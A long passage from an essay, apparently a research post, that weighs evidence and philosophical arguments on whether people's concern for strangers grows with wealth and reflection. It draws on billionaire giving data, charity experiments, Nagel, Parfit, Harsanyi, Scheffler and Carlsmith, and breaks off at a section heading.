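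In *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (2025), Balkir, Saez and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking people by wealth. They matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to tax returns and found that this group gave 11.4 per cent of its income to charity in 2018–20, compared with 1.5 per cent for the population as a whole.

| Americans | Share of income given |
|---|---|
| Income groups covering about 99 per cent of households | 1.4 to 2.0 per cent |
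| Incomes of $2 million to $5 million | 3.4 per cent |
| Incomes of $10 million or more | 8.6 per cent |
| The 300 or so wealthiest after the top 100 | 9.2 per cent |
| The 100 or so wealthiest | 12.8 per cent |

The last two rows use a broader measure of income. It includes the profits of the businesses these people own, even if the businesses don't pay them out, but leaves out rises in share prices until they sell the shares. The choice of measure matters a great deal because the top 400 reported only about 40 per cent of this income on their tax returns. Their gifts came to about 27 per cent of what they reported, but only 0.6 per cent of their wealth each year. If a fortune grows by 15 per cent in a good year for shares, a gift of 0.6 per cent of the fortune is 4 per cent of the gain.

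In a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025), the economist David Splinter objects that family fortunes are spread over several tax returns and that the study counts some capital income twice. If he is right, the group has less income than the study estimates and probably gives more than 11.4 per cent of it.

Forethought says that wealth is barely correlated with the share people give, and that the correlation might even be negative within rich countries. That seems right for most of the range, but Americans at the very top give a share several times higher than those in the middle.

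Part of the rise may be due to tax subsidies. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), a report highly critical of wealthy donors, estimates that taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of every dollar an ultra-wealthy American donates. A donor who pays 27 cents to give a dollar has a reason to give more, even if their own wants are no closer to being met.

Suppose we ignore price and assume that income alone explains the rise in the share given. In the general formula from the last section, where both wants flatten but concern for others flattens more slowly, two households determine the curve. If one gives 1.8 per cent of $100,000 and the other, from the richest hundred, gives 12.8 per cent of about $1.1 billion, the curve reaches an even split between self and others at an income of about $9 trillion a year. If the first household gives 1.5 per cent instead, the even split comes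 at half that income. A small change in the data therefore moves the answer by trillions of dollars, and the curve's shape beyond $1.1 billion is an assumption. The calculation also treats everything people don't give away as spent on themselves, which is far from true of billionaires.

### What billionaires do with the rest

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 per cent, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing the principal, and they give away around $50 billion, about 6 per cent of that. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think giving is perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of what billionaires actually spend.

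Both can be true, as an example scaled down to one billionaire with $5 billion shows. The notional return is $250 million a year, of which about $16 million goes to charity. Personal spending would be between $16 million and $62 million. Ignoring tax, the remaining $170 million to $220 million goes back into the fortune.

The 6 per cent figure supports Forethought's tentative conclusion that even vastly greater wealth will not significantly increase the fraction people spend on altruistic ends. If concern for strangers already governed how billionaires use their money, we would expect more than 6 per cent of the return to reach strangers. The spending figure is evidence against that conclusion. An ordinary household gives away about 2 per cent of its income and spends most of the rest on itself. A billionaire who divides spending four to one, or even equally, between self and others devotes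 a much larger share to others, as the argument predicts.

Which figure is more relevant depends on what the savings are for. Most billionaires could not spend all their savings on their own comfort. The average household in the top 400 had $8 billion, about 800 times the $10 million that most people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey thought would buy their ideal life. The money might be for heirs, for control of a company, for a place on the Forbes list, or for giving away later. Forethought points out that people with impartial aims have a particular reason to save, since invested wealth can help more people in the future. An altruist who let a fortune grow for forty years and then gave it all away would look selfish until the final year.

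Estates offer some evidence about this. For single members of the top 400 who died, deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, removed 55 per cent of the estate's value before tax. But the estates' declared value was only 39 per cent of what Forbes had estimated, so charity received between a tenth and a fifth of the Forbes figure if it accounted for at least half of the deductions. The number of deaths was small, but this share is far more than 0.6 per cent a year would suggest, though still far less than the whole fortune. Bequests can also take years to be paid. The estate of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid out a $3.1 billion bequest seven years after he died, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026).

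Promises to give shouldn't be added to the figures for gifts. Bill Gates has pledged to give away virtually all of his fortune, although his foundation had a long record of giving before he made that pledge. More than 200 very rich people have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Some are founders who became rich recently, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who signed in 2024. The pledge is not legally binding, and a signatory can wait until death to keep it. It is fair evidence of what these people would like to do, or would like others to think they will do.

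The $50 billion estimate is rough. MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with a figure of $190 billion for donations in 2022 by everyone with more than $30 million, then assign about a quarter of it to billionaires because they hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. This assumes that billionaires give the same proportion of their wealth as the rest of the group, so the estimate can't be used to find out whether people give a larger proportion as their wealth rises from $30 million to $1 billion.

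Newer figures do not settle how large the impartial part is. Ultra-wealthy Americans gave $107 billion in 2025, 43 per cent more than in 2022 (Randall 2026, *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning*). Large fortunes grew over those years too, so the share of wealth given may not have risen. Giving also varies widely between people, which totals don't show. MacKenzie Scott gave $7 billion in 2025, about a third of the American "megagifts" in one count (Lake 2026, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*). An average that depends so heavily on one donor describes a typical billionaire poorly. A few people may have passed their thresholds while most have not, or most may have no threshold to pass.

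### Windfalls

Rich people may differ from others in ways that their money did not cause. For example, someone who cares little about strangers might find it easier to build a fortune. Researchers can get around this problem by giving money to people who did not earn it.

*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a pair of wealthy donors gave 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States $10,000 each. On average, the recipients spent over $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity. Half had to share their spending decisions on Twitter and half had to keep them private, but the two groups were similarly generous.

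So people who might ordinarily give away 2 per cent of their income gave about 17 per cent of this money to charity. Recipients had three months to spend everything and could not save or invest it, according to My Modern Met's *Scientists Gave People $10,000 To Study How Generous They Would Be*, which helps to explain the difference. A person can enjoy buying only so much in three months, so the experiment made their wants for themselves level off early. In that respect, it is closer than an ordinary pay rise to the situation in the argument's third step.

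The recipients had just received a large gift from strangers, which might make anyone more willing to pass some of it on. They had also volunteered through the social media channels of TED, the conference organisation, and may have been more idealistic than their neighbours. The $6,400 figure overstates their generosity, since it includes treats that recipients shared with other people, as Big Think notes. A man who takes his wife out to dinner, for example, benefits himself as well as her.

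*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2021) varied the size of a windfall. Participants, between 168 and 177 at each level, entered a lottery for €5, €100 or €1,000 and committed in advance to donate some fraction of the prize if they won. As the prize grew, they promised more euros but a smaller fraction. Giving away the whole prize, the most common choice in experiments of this kind, disappeared at the higher stakes. People still promised about 20 per cent of the €1,000 prize, and the number who split the prize equally was about the same at all three levels.

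The argument predicts that people will give away a larger share as they become wealthier. Here the share fell as the prize grew, but a €1,000 prize does not make anyone wealthy. Someone with rent to pay has many good uses for €1,000 and hardly any for €5, so giving away the €5 is a cheap way to feel generous. The result suggests that small gifts are weak evidence of impartial concern, since they may come only from a satiable want to do one's share.

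Real jackpots would be a better test than either experiment, because chance picks the winner and the money lasts. They could show whether becoming a multimillionaire changes what a person gives. But even the largest jackpots leave winners much poorer than the people on the Forbes list, so they couldn't show what someone would do with the resources of a star.

### Less selfish, or less in need of money?

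If rich people do treat strangers better, it might be because they care more about strangers, or because being kind requires less sacrifice when one is rich. The second explanation is more useful for the argument because it would apply to anyone who became rich.

Two households that care equally about a stranger can act differently because one is richer. Suppose each receives, by mistake, an envelope containing €20 that belongs to the stranger. One household spends €20,000 a year and the other €200,000. If the value of money is logarithmic, keeping the €20 is worth about 0.001 units to the poorer household and 0.0001 to the richer one. If returning it is worth 0.0005 units to both, because they care equally about the stranger, only the richer household sends it back.

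In a Dutch city, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021, *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*) delivered envelopes addressed to someone else to randomly chosen households in expensive and cheap homes. The residents did not know that they were in a study. Some envelopes contained cash and others a transfer card that only the addressee could use, so the researchers could separate the temptation of the money from the trouble of returning a letter. They found no sign that richer households behaved worse. In a 2017 version of the paper, they reported that the rich behaved better in the raw data, but that the difference in underlying concern for others vanished once they allowed for the pressures of poverty and for how much less an extra euro is worth to a rich household.

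Earlier lost-letter experiments found large differences between neighbourhoods. Holland, Silva and Mace (2012), in *Lost Letter Measure of Variation in Altruistic Behaviour in 20 Neighbourhoods*, dropped letters around London and found that the odds of return were 91 per cent lower in the poorest areas than in the wealthiest. (If 90 per cent of letters came back from a wealthy area, about 45 per cent would come back from a poor one.) *Human altruistic tendencies vary with both the costliness of selfless acts* reports a similar effect of neighbourhood, and that people were about half as likely to return a letter if they would probably have to go to a post office and buy a stamp. But anyone can pick up a letter from a pavement, and poor areas differ from rich ones in many ways besides income. Researchers know much more about who made the decision when they deliver the envelope to a particular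 home.

If the 2017 analysis is right, needing money less is enough to make people act more generously, and the rich are not otherwise a special kind of person. This would be the mechanism behind the third step, operating in ordinary households. But returning a letter takes honesty as much as altruism, and an honest person may return it without caring what happens to the addressee. The experiment also cannot distinguish a concern for others that levels off from one that does not, because once the envelope is returned there is nothing more to give.

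### How much of it is impartial

None of the figures so far measure impartial concern, because most of what people do for others is for people they know or resemble. In the $10,000 experiment, about $4,700 of the $6,400 went to beneficiaries other than charities. Charitable gifts also often benefit people close to the donor. According to EconoFact, low-income American households give 43 to 55 per cent of their donations to religious purposes, and high-income households give 32 to 39 per cent. Some of that money helps strangers, but some maintains the donor's own church. The Charities Aid Foundation, a British charity that surveys donors around the world, also reports that Americans still prefer to give closer to home.

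Economists have tried to measure partiality directly. In *Moral Universalism* (2022), Benjamin Enke, Ricardo Rodríguez-Padilla and Florian Zimmermann asked a representative sample of Americans to divide hypothetical sums of money between a stranger and a member of one of their own groups, such as a neighbour or someone who shared their religion. Their scale runs from fully universalist, for a person who always splits the money equally, to not universalist at all, for a person who gives it all to the member of their own group. Alexander Cappelen, Enke and Bertil Tungodden later asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries similar questions. People vary widely, but on average they favour their own groups.

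The person making these choices is not one of the recipients. Someone can split $100 evenly between a neighbour and a stranger in a survey without ever giving money to either. Universalism therefore measures how people weigh some others against other others, while the giving figures come closer to measuring how they weigh themselves against everyone else. People who score high on one may not score high on the other. In the American sample, universalists gave more to global causes but less to local ones, and richer people were less universalist than poorer people. If wealth causes that last difference, people might give more as they grow richer, but a smaller share of their giving might be impartial.

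How much this matters for the argument depends on which group a person favours. A woman who favours her friends will not need a galaxy's resources to provide for them, because she has only so many friends and each can use only so much. Favouritism towards a nation or a faith has no such limit, because there could always be more citizens or believers. How a person divides $100 between a neighbour and a stranger is not evidence of whether they would prefer a thousand planets of their compatriots to two thousand planets of foreigners.

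### Richer countries and richer generations

Barnett argued from history that people have become far richer without obviously giving away a larger fraction of their income, though he regards the question as unsettled. Comparisons between countries seem to support him, since people in richer countries tend to give a smaller share. Hilborn Charity eNews' *People in Wealthy Countries Donate Significantly Less than Low-Income Countries* reports a Charities Aid Foundation survey of more than 50,000 people in 101 countries, in which those in low-income countries gave 1.45 per cent of their income to good causes, about twice the share in high-income countries. BriefGlance's *The Generosity Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 2026 global study, with averages of 1.6 per cent in Africa, 0.6 per cent in Europe and 2.8 per cent in Nigeria, the highest of any country.

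One reply is that in Europe the state does much of what relatives, neighbours and congregations do elsewhere. A Swede who gives nothing to the unemployed family next door has already helped to support it through taxes. Taxes are compulsory, and they also insure the person who pays them, so we cannot count them all as altruism. But many voters support welfare spending they never expect to need, and figures for charitable giving miss whatever concern lies behind those votes. The reply works less well for strangers abroad, since most rich countries spend under 0.7 per cent of their national income on foreign aid.

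The high shares in poorer countries may also have little to do with impartial concern. BriefGlance attributes the shift in global giving to community bonds and local needs. People whose neighbours are in serious trouble have more occasions to give, but they are giving to someone they know. A low share can come from free-riding, when people want a problem solved but would rather others paid.

The most relevant reply to the argument is that people may start giving only above some threshold of wealth. The person described in the last section, with a logarithmic want and very small concern for strangers, would give nothing until they had $1 billion. A country of such people could become twenty times richer without donating anything. So the flat share donated over two centuries of growth is not evidence against such a threshold, because almost nobody has reached it.

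That reply makes the argument harder to test. If ordinary incomes are too low to reveal the impartial part, the evidence has to come from the very rich, and their behaviour only partly supports the argument. They give a larger share than other people. But a man whose concern for strangers outweighed his other wants once he had $1 billion would give away more than 0.6 per cent of an $8 billion fortune each year, unless he were saving the rest for strangers too. If he isn't saving it for them, either his threshold is higher or he wants the money for something other than helping strangers.

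Even the best data on billionaires would leave out most of the range of possible wealth. There are eleven powers of ten between $1 and $100 billion, and another twelve between owning one star and owning a trillion. The share of wealth a donor gives to others could be fixed, rise slowly, or jump at a threshold of a quadrillion dollars, and all three could fit what a given donor has done so far. At the scale of stars, a fixed share would leave almost everything to the self-regarding part, while the threshold would leave it almost nothing.

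## What reflection might do to the balance

The four-step argument is about what people would want after reflection, so their behaviour today is only a starting point. A man who gives strangers 1 per cent of his income might, after thinking about it for a very long time, want to give them nearly everything. He might also decide that giving was a habit he picked up from his parents, and no longer want to do it.

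Philosophers disagree about which way reflection ought to push him. Psychologists have studied which way it pushes people in practice, but only over much shorter periods.

### Weight, scope and levelling off

Reflection could change a person's concern for others in three ways. It could change the *weight* of the concern, which is how much a benefit to a stranger matters compared with the same benefit to oneself. It could change the *scope*, which is whose interests count. Someone who began by caring about their compatriots might later include foreigners, animals or artificial minds. It could also change whether the concern *levels off*. A woman who wanted nobody to be poor might come to want as many happy lives as possible, or the reverse.

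The three changes have different effects on the woman in the earlier example. She values x dollars for herself at ln x and each dollar for strangers at 10⁻⁹, so she keeps the first $1 billion and gives away the rest.

| Change after reflection | She starts giving at | Who gets the rest of an unlimited fortune |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | Strangers |
| Strangers weigh 1,000 times as much | $1 million | Strangers |
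| She counts people abroad, whom a dollar helps 100 times as much | $10 million | Strangers |
| $1 trillion is enough to meet her concern fully | $1 billion | Herself, after strangers have had $1 trillion |

Changes in the weight or scope of her concern affect only the point at which she starts giving, which hardly matters at the scale of galaxies. If her concern levels off, she keeps almost everything, however much weight she gives to strangers before that point. So the argument depends most on whether her concern levels off, while the classic philosophical arguments about partiality are mostly about weight and scope.

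### Two patients in a burns ward

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel starts from our ability to think about the world from no particular position in it. We can each describe our own life as one among billions without saying which one is ours. Nagel calls this the impersonal standpoint and asks what still seems to matter when we take it up.

Thomas Nagel imagines being rescued from a fire and lying in hospital with severe burns. The patient in the next bed, also badly burned, says he hopes they will both be given morphine. It would be bizarre for Nagel to reply that the patient obviously has a reason to want morphine for himself, but no apparent reason to want it for anyone else. Nagel's pain seems bad in a way that gives anybody a reason to want it to stop, and he can see that without knowing whose pain it is. If this is true of his pain, it is also true of the other patient's.

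Someone who accepts this has a reason to give more weight to other people's suffering, and to count the suffering of any creature that can feel pain. Their concern might still level off, because a concern to relieve pain is fully met once nobody is in pain. Nagel's example gives no reason to create new patients just to make them comfortable. He also doesn't think that everything a person wants gives others a reason to want it for them. If I badly want to climb Kilimanjaro, I have a reason to train for it, but it doesn't follow that strangers have a reason to want me to reach the top.

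Henry Sidgwick had already described the main difficulty for arguments of this kind in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He agreed that from "the point of view of the universe" one person's good is no more important than another's. But he also thought that the difference between one person and another is real and fundamental, and that it is reasonable for me to care about how my own life goes in a way I don't care about other lives. An egoist can grant that a neighbour's pain is bad from the impersonal standpoint and still ask why they should act from that standpoint. If the egoist claims only to be pursuing their own happiness, and not that this happiness is good from the universe's point of view, they have made no claim that the argument can extend to other people.

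Sidgwick found both self-interest and impartial benevolence compelling as principles, and could not show that either overrides the other. He called this the dualism of practical reason, and he ended the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* by admitting failure. His case counts against the hope that reflection will make people impartial, since he reflected on this question for most of his career and remained divided.

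How much this matters for the four-step argument depends on the first step, as it did for the man who gave his own good strict priority. An egoist has no use for resources beyond what fully meets his own wants. But Sidgwick's egoist seeks the *greatest* happiness for himself, so he would keep every star that made him even slightly happier.

### What if there is less to a self than we think?

Derek Parfit tried to weaken egoism by asking what makes a future person me. In *Reasons and Persons*, he argues that the answer lies in physical and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which come in degrees, and that there is no deep further fact beyond them.

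In one of Parfit's cases, a surgeon moves each half of my brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with my memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be identical to me, and it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them is. Yet I would have survived if only one half had been transplanted successfully, so it would be absurd to regard the success of both transplants as being as bad as death. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is psychological connection, not identity. I have fewer of these connections to myself in forty years than to myself tomorrow.

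If so, I have less reason than I thought to treat my own distant future as special. Parfit says he found this consoling. The boundary between his life and other people's came to seem less important to him, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about theirs.

A person can come to care less about his own future without caring more about others. A man who stops caring about himself at eighty might save less for his pension and spend the money on himself today. Parfit's argument, if it works, lowers the weight of a person's future self, which makes other people count for more by comparison, but it doesn't determine how many other people there should be.

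Bernard Williams replies to Parfit in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). On his view, I care about my future mainly because there are things I now want to do with it. Some of these, which he calls *ground projects*, are so central that without them I would have no particular reason to go on living. A composer who lives for her music doesn't need a theory of personal identity to want to finish her symphony, so hearing about divided brains gives her no reason to want it less. Williams adds that it can't be reasonable to ask someone to give up such a project for the general good, since the project is what gives them an interest in being part of the world.

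This seems right about the symphony, but a composer needs only a piano and some quiet, and a single star system could provide those several billion times over. Williams points out that ground projects need not be selfish. Most of the projects that give lives their point need few resources by cosmic standards, so people could keep them and leave nearly all the resources free. The exceptions are projects that can always get bigger, such as spreading one's religion or nation, and Williams's argument protects these as much as the composer's.

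### Not knowing who you will be

John Harsanyi's *impartial observer*, which he introduced in papers of 1953 and 1955, is a different argument from his theorem about adding up utilities. The observer must choose between societies without knowing which person in them he will be. He has an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's tastes as well as their income. Harsanyi says that a rational observer would choose the society that gives him the highest expected utility, and with n people this is

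(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.

Suppose one person in a society has a welfare of 100 and the other nine have 10 each, while in a second society all ten have 30. The average is 19 in the first society and 30 in the second, so the observer chooses the second. A person who knew they would be the one with 100 would choose the first. Harsanyi thinks this shows that their preference is not a moral one.

Suppose a third society has the same ten people at 30 and ten more at 20. Its average is 25, so an observer who is certain to exist still prefers the second society. But we could instead let him be any of the twenty possible people, and count never being born as 0. The second society then offers him a one-in-two chance of 30, which is worth 15, and the third offers him 25, so the ten extra lives now count in the third society's favour.

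Impartiality doesn't determine which lottery to use. The first lottery produces concern for average welfare, which levels off, and the second produces concern for total welfare, which doesn't. Two people could therefore follow Harsanyi's method carefully and still disagree about the argument's second step.

There is also a gap between the observer's choice and mine. A rich man can agree that he would choose the more equal society if he didn't know who he was, and then point out that he does know. Samuel Scheffler offers him a principled way of saying this in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). People naturally care about their own lives and projects far out of proportion to their importance in an impartial ranking, and Scheffler thinks morality can reflect that fact. He proposes a permission to give one's own interests extra weight. In a simple version, if helping would cost me s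 and bring others a benefit of b, I may refuse so long as

b ≤ M × s,

where M is some fixed number. If M is 1,000, I needn't give up a finger to save a stranger's finger, but I must give it up if the benefit to others is more than a thousand times as great as my loss.

A permission like this leaves people much freedom in daily life but very little when the stakes are cosmic, because s has a limit and b doesn't. The most a person can lose is everything that makes their own life good. If we count that as one good life, they may refuse to help only when others would gain no more than M good lives.

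The estimate of 10³² lives for a civilisation spread across the stars is about 10²² lives for each person now alive. A person would therefore need an M of about 10²² to be allowed to use an equal share of the cosmos only for their own life. If the lives are spread evenly over 10²² stars, keeping even one star system would take an M of roughly ten billion. With an M of 10 million, Christiano's figure above which donating to almost anything makes no sense, they could keep about a thousandth of one star system.

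The calculation assumes that benefits to others add up without limit. If a person's impartial values had a ceiling worth less than M good lives, the permission would never run out. It also assumes that the person's own interests level off. If someone could use each extra star to live longer, and benefited from it as much as other people would, they could keep every star with any M greater than 1. The permission also need not be a fixed multiple. Everyone might instead be allowed to keep half of what they own, or never be required to give up a ground project, whatever others stand to gain. At the scale of galaxies, the first rule would protect a great deal, while the second would protect very little for most people, because their projects are small.

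Scheffler's permission is about what morality demands, and a person can recognise a demand without wanting to meet it. When the permission no longer applies, the rich man ought to give, but he might still prefer not to.

### When reflection favours oneself, or a limit

Reflection can also undermine concern for others. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would reject her feelings if she knew that they came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice. Much ordinary generosity could have a similar motive. Forethought points out that people today have strong practical reasons to go along with the moral views of those around them, because unusual views invite disapproval and make it harder to cooperate. A person who owned a galaxy and depended on nobody might find that some of their altruism had only been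 a way to get along with others.

But selfish wants have embarrassing origins too. A man may discover that he wants a larger house only because his brother has one. Learning where one's wants come from could weaken either self-interest or concern for others, and it is hard to say in advance which it would weaken more.

Carlsmith gives two further examples in which new experiences make people more concerned with themselves. In one, a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. In the other, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to regard that time as the highest good. They say they have finally understood how good it is, while their friends say they are addicted. If each extra year in the machine seemed as valuable to them as the one before, the argument's first step would not hold for them.

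A thoughtful person might also conclude that only their own experiences matter to them in the end, but that cooperating with others is usually the best way to get what they want. They would be considerate to their neighbours, who can return favours, but would have no reason to fill a galaxy with happy strangers who could never do anything for them.

Another possibility is that a person stays altruistic but comes to think that value has a limit. Someone who starts with the total view might think about the devil's tickets for extra years of life and retreat to a view with a ceiling. Reflection can also lead towards the total view. Carlsmith's Cindy is an average utilitarian who would switch to maximising total welfare if she learned more about what her view implies. Forethought lists the exact mathematical form of any diminishing returns among the many details on which reflective people might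 never agree, at least if there are no objective moral facts to guide them.

Present agreement is weak evidence that people would still agree after reflection. Forethought compares people today to walkers who set off from the same spot and have gone only 10 metres. They are bound to be close together, whatever direction each took. After 100 miles, small differences in direction would put them very far apart.

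### People who would reject their own reflective self

Even if we knew what a person would conclude after reflection, they might not want to act on it. Forethought asks the reader to imagine buying a birthday present for their partner. You might strongly suspect that after countless years of sincere ethical reflection you would want to spend the money differently, perhaps because you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests any special importance. Would you spend it that way now?

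Many people would buy the present. Williams would probably have approved. He thought that if a man can save only his wife or another person, and stops to check that morality permits him to choose his wife, he has had "one thought too many". Forethought suspects that most people today would be confused by the idea of reflecting on what is best, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealized self unpleasantly alien. Explanations might not help much, because an argument that would persuade someone if they had a far better mind and a million years to think might not persuade them now. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

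Carlsmith illustrates the alien creature by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something no human can understand. Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. It is hard to say whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or went wrong as he developed.

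Carlsmith sees a problem with each way of choosing a method of reflection to settle this. If a person's present attitudes determine the method, they may be torn about which one to trust, and they have no way to discover that they chose badly. If their idealized attitudes determine it, the choice is circular, because the method was needed to find out what those attitudes are. A person's later approval of the method isn't enough either, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing. The order in which a person reads books and meets people might also permanently affect their attitudes. Carlsmith thinks our possible reflective selves are best treated as advisers, and that each of us still has to choose how far to listen to them.

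Idealized preferences depend on reflecting *in ways the agent endorses*. If a man refuses in advance to endorse any reflection that would end his special love for his partner, his idealized preferences include that love. The argument can still hold, because his partner can use only so much. The gift and everything else he might do for her would leave the galaxies untouched, and he could take his reflective self's advice about what to do with them.

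People who protect something larger are harder to deal with. Forethought expects some to reflect only within limits, just as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. They might ask how best to serve their religion or the natural environment, or insist from the start that the interests of biological humans come first. They have already ruled out some of the changes in scope that reflection might have produced, and their fixed starting points would determine what happens to a galaxy.

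### Do arguments make people give more?

Psychologists and philosophers can test whether reading an argument leads people to give more money away, though nobody can run an experiment on a million years of reflection.

Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, compared arguments with stories. Across four experiments, people read a philosophical argument for giving, a story about a child whose life had improved because of donations, both, or a control text such as a passage from a school physics book. In three of the experiments, they had a 10 per cent chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity; in the fourth, the $10 was hypothetical. People who read the story gave about $1 more on average than the control group. The arguments had a similar effect in some versions of the experiment and none in others.

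Schwitzgebel then held a contest for a better argument. In the final round, according to Nautilus, people who read one of the five finalists gave between $3.32 and $3.98 of a possible $10, compared with $2.58 in the control group. Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning argument, and *Can Philosophy Make People Generous?* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces part of it. They write that $25 can prevent someone in a poor country from going blind, and that most of us would pay $25,000 or more to save our own child's sight. They argue that the suffering of children in poor countries surely matters more than a thousandth as much as our own child's.

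The winning argument works much like Scheffler's permission with M set at 1,000. It allows readers to be extremely partial and still concludes that they should give, because the benefit is so cheap. The Marginal Revolution post notes that it was also the shortest and least purely philosophical of the arguments, and suggests that these features helped it win.

A larger study by Brodie, Schwitzgebel, Nemirow and Cushman, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, tested all 90 arguments that people had sent in. Each of 8,982 participants read one. The arguments did better when they mentioned children, described exactly what a donation would achieve, or stressed that a small sum could do a lot of good. Mentioning that all persons are equivalent had comparatively little effect, as did appealing to the reader's self-interest.

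Schwitzgebel reported some early figures on donations in *what types of argument convince people* (2024). Eight of the arguments used a veil of ignorance, in which people choose without knowing who they will be, or a similar exercise in taking another's perspective. Readers of these gave about 14 cents less than other readers, a difference that could easily be chance. So the kind of reasoning Harsanyi relied on seems not to have increased donations. Six arguments began with the reader's feelings about someone close by and extended them to distant people who are similar in the important respects, a method Schwitzgebel associates with the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi. Readers of these gave 47 cents more than others. That looks more like a change in scope, but the six included the most successful argument of all, which had many other effective features and may account for much of the difference.

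In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,260 American adults and analysed the answers of the 975 who passed checks on attention and speed. Everyone had a chance of winning a larger prize, $100, and could promise some of it to a highly rated charity working on global poverty. Before deciding how much to promise, one group read a version of Singer's argument that we should help distant children as readily as a child drowning in front of us, along with a suggestion that evolution may explain why we feel less for people far away. A second group saw an appeal built around a photograph of one child, and two more groups got both appeals in different orders.

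| What people read first | Average promised from $100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $35.66 |
| The argument | $41.83 |
| The emotional appeal | $45.51 |
| The emotional appeal, then the argument | $43.94 |
| The argument, then the emotional appeal | $47.40 |

The argument raised donations by about $6, but the evidence for this is not strong. The researchers tested only for an increase, and the main result would narrowly miss the conventional standard of significance under the more usual test, which allows for a change in either direction.

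The argument probably didn't make people care more, either. Participants rated their sympathy for children in severe poverty and their sense of moral responsibility to help them, and the ratings were about the same in all five groups. Perhaps the argument reminded people of a concern they already had. The most effective features of the 90 arguments suggest something similar. Telling someone that a few dollars will buy a mosquito net changes their beliefs about what money can do, so they should give more even if their concern for strangers stays the same.

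The effects may not last, either. A philosophy teacher who commented on Schwitzgebel's post said that Singer's argument had persuaded several students to give to charity, but that the ones the teacher followed up with had stopped after the semester ended. We also can't tell from gifts this small whether someone's concern levels off, because the giver may only want to do their share.

### People who reflect for a living

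Professional ethicists have spent years on these arguments, so if reflection makes people more generous, they should give more than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments across five American states. The professors rated how good or bad various actions were, then reported their own behavior.

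The ethicists had somewhat stricter views about giving to charity and eating meat. On none of the eight issues in the survey did they behave significantly better than both of the other groups. The link between what ethicists believed and what they did was weakest for charity. Schwitzgebel gives the figures for donations in a comment on his 2024 post:

| Professors | Gave nothing in 2008 | Average share of income given by the rest |
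|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 4 per cent | 3.7 per cent |
| Other philosophers | 10 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Other departments | 6 per cent | 3.6 per cent |

Schwitzgebel finds these numbers hard to interpret. Ethicists gave more than other philosophers, who are probably the people most like them, but about the same as professors in other fields. All of the figures are self-reported.

In an earlier version of the paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust describe several ways reflection might relate to behaviour. Reflection might improve behaviour, or it might change neither attitudes nor behaviour. People might use it to justify what they were going to do anyway. Or it might lead them to moral truths that they then fail to act on. The results for charity and meat fit the last possibility best, since the ethicists held stricter views but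 behaved much the same.

*The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schoenegger and Wagner, 2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again the ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues, and on some issues their attitudes were more lenient. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and also reported acting on them. This may be the best evidence that long reflection can change what people do, in this case by extending their concern to animals. But perhaps people who already care about animals are more likely to become ethicists.

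These results count against the idea that reflection reliably makes people give more. They are weaker evidence about idealized preferences, because a professor may sincerely wish to give 20 per cent and never do it. Carlsmith thinks no method of idealizing can answer for us questions like whether such a wish is part of what the person "really" wants.

### Quick decisions

A well-known 2012 experiment by the psychologists David Rand and Joshua Greene and the biologist Martin Nowak seemed to show that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them less generous. People in an anonymous four-person game put about 15 percentage points more of their money into a common project when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait.

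That figure left out people who broke the time limits. This could bias the result, because people who manage to decide quickly may be surer that they want to cooperate. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 new runs of the experiment and analysed the data both with and without the people who broke the limits. They concluded that the pattern of results was consistent with this kind of selection and no effect of time pressure on cooperation.

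In any case, a few seconds' delay has little in common with the reflection the argument requires. But the failed replication does remove one reason to believe that people are generous only until they stop to think.

### Monks who deny the self

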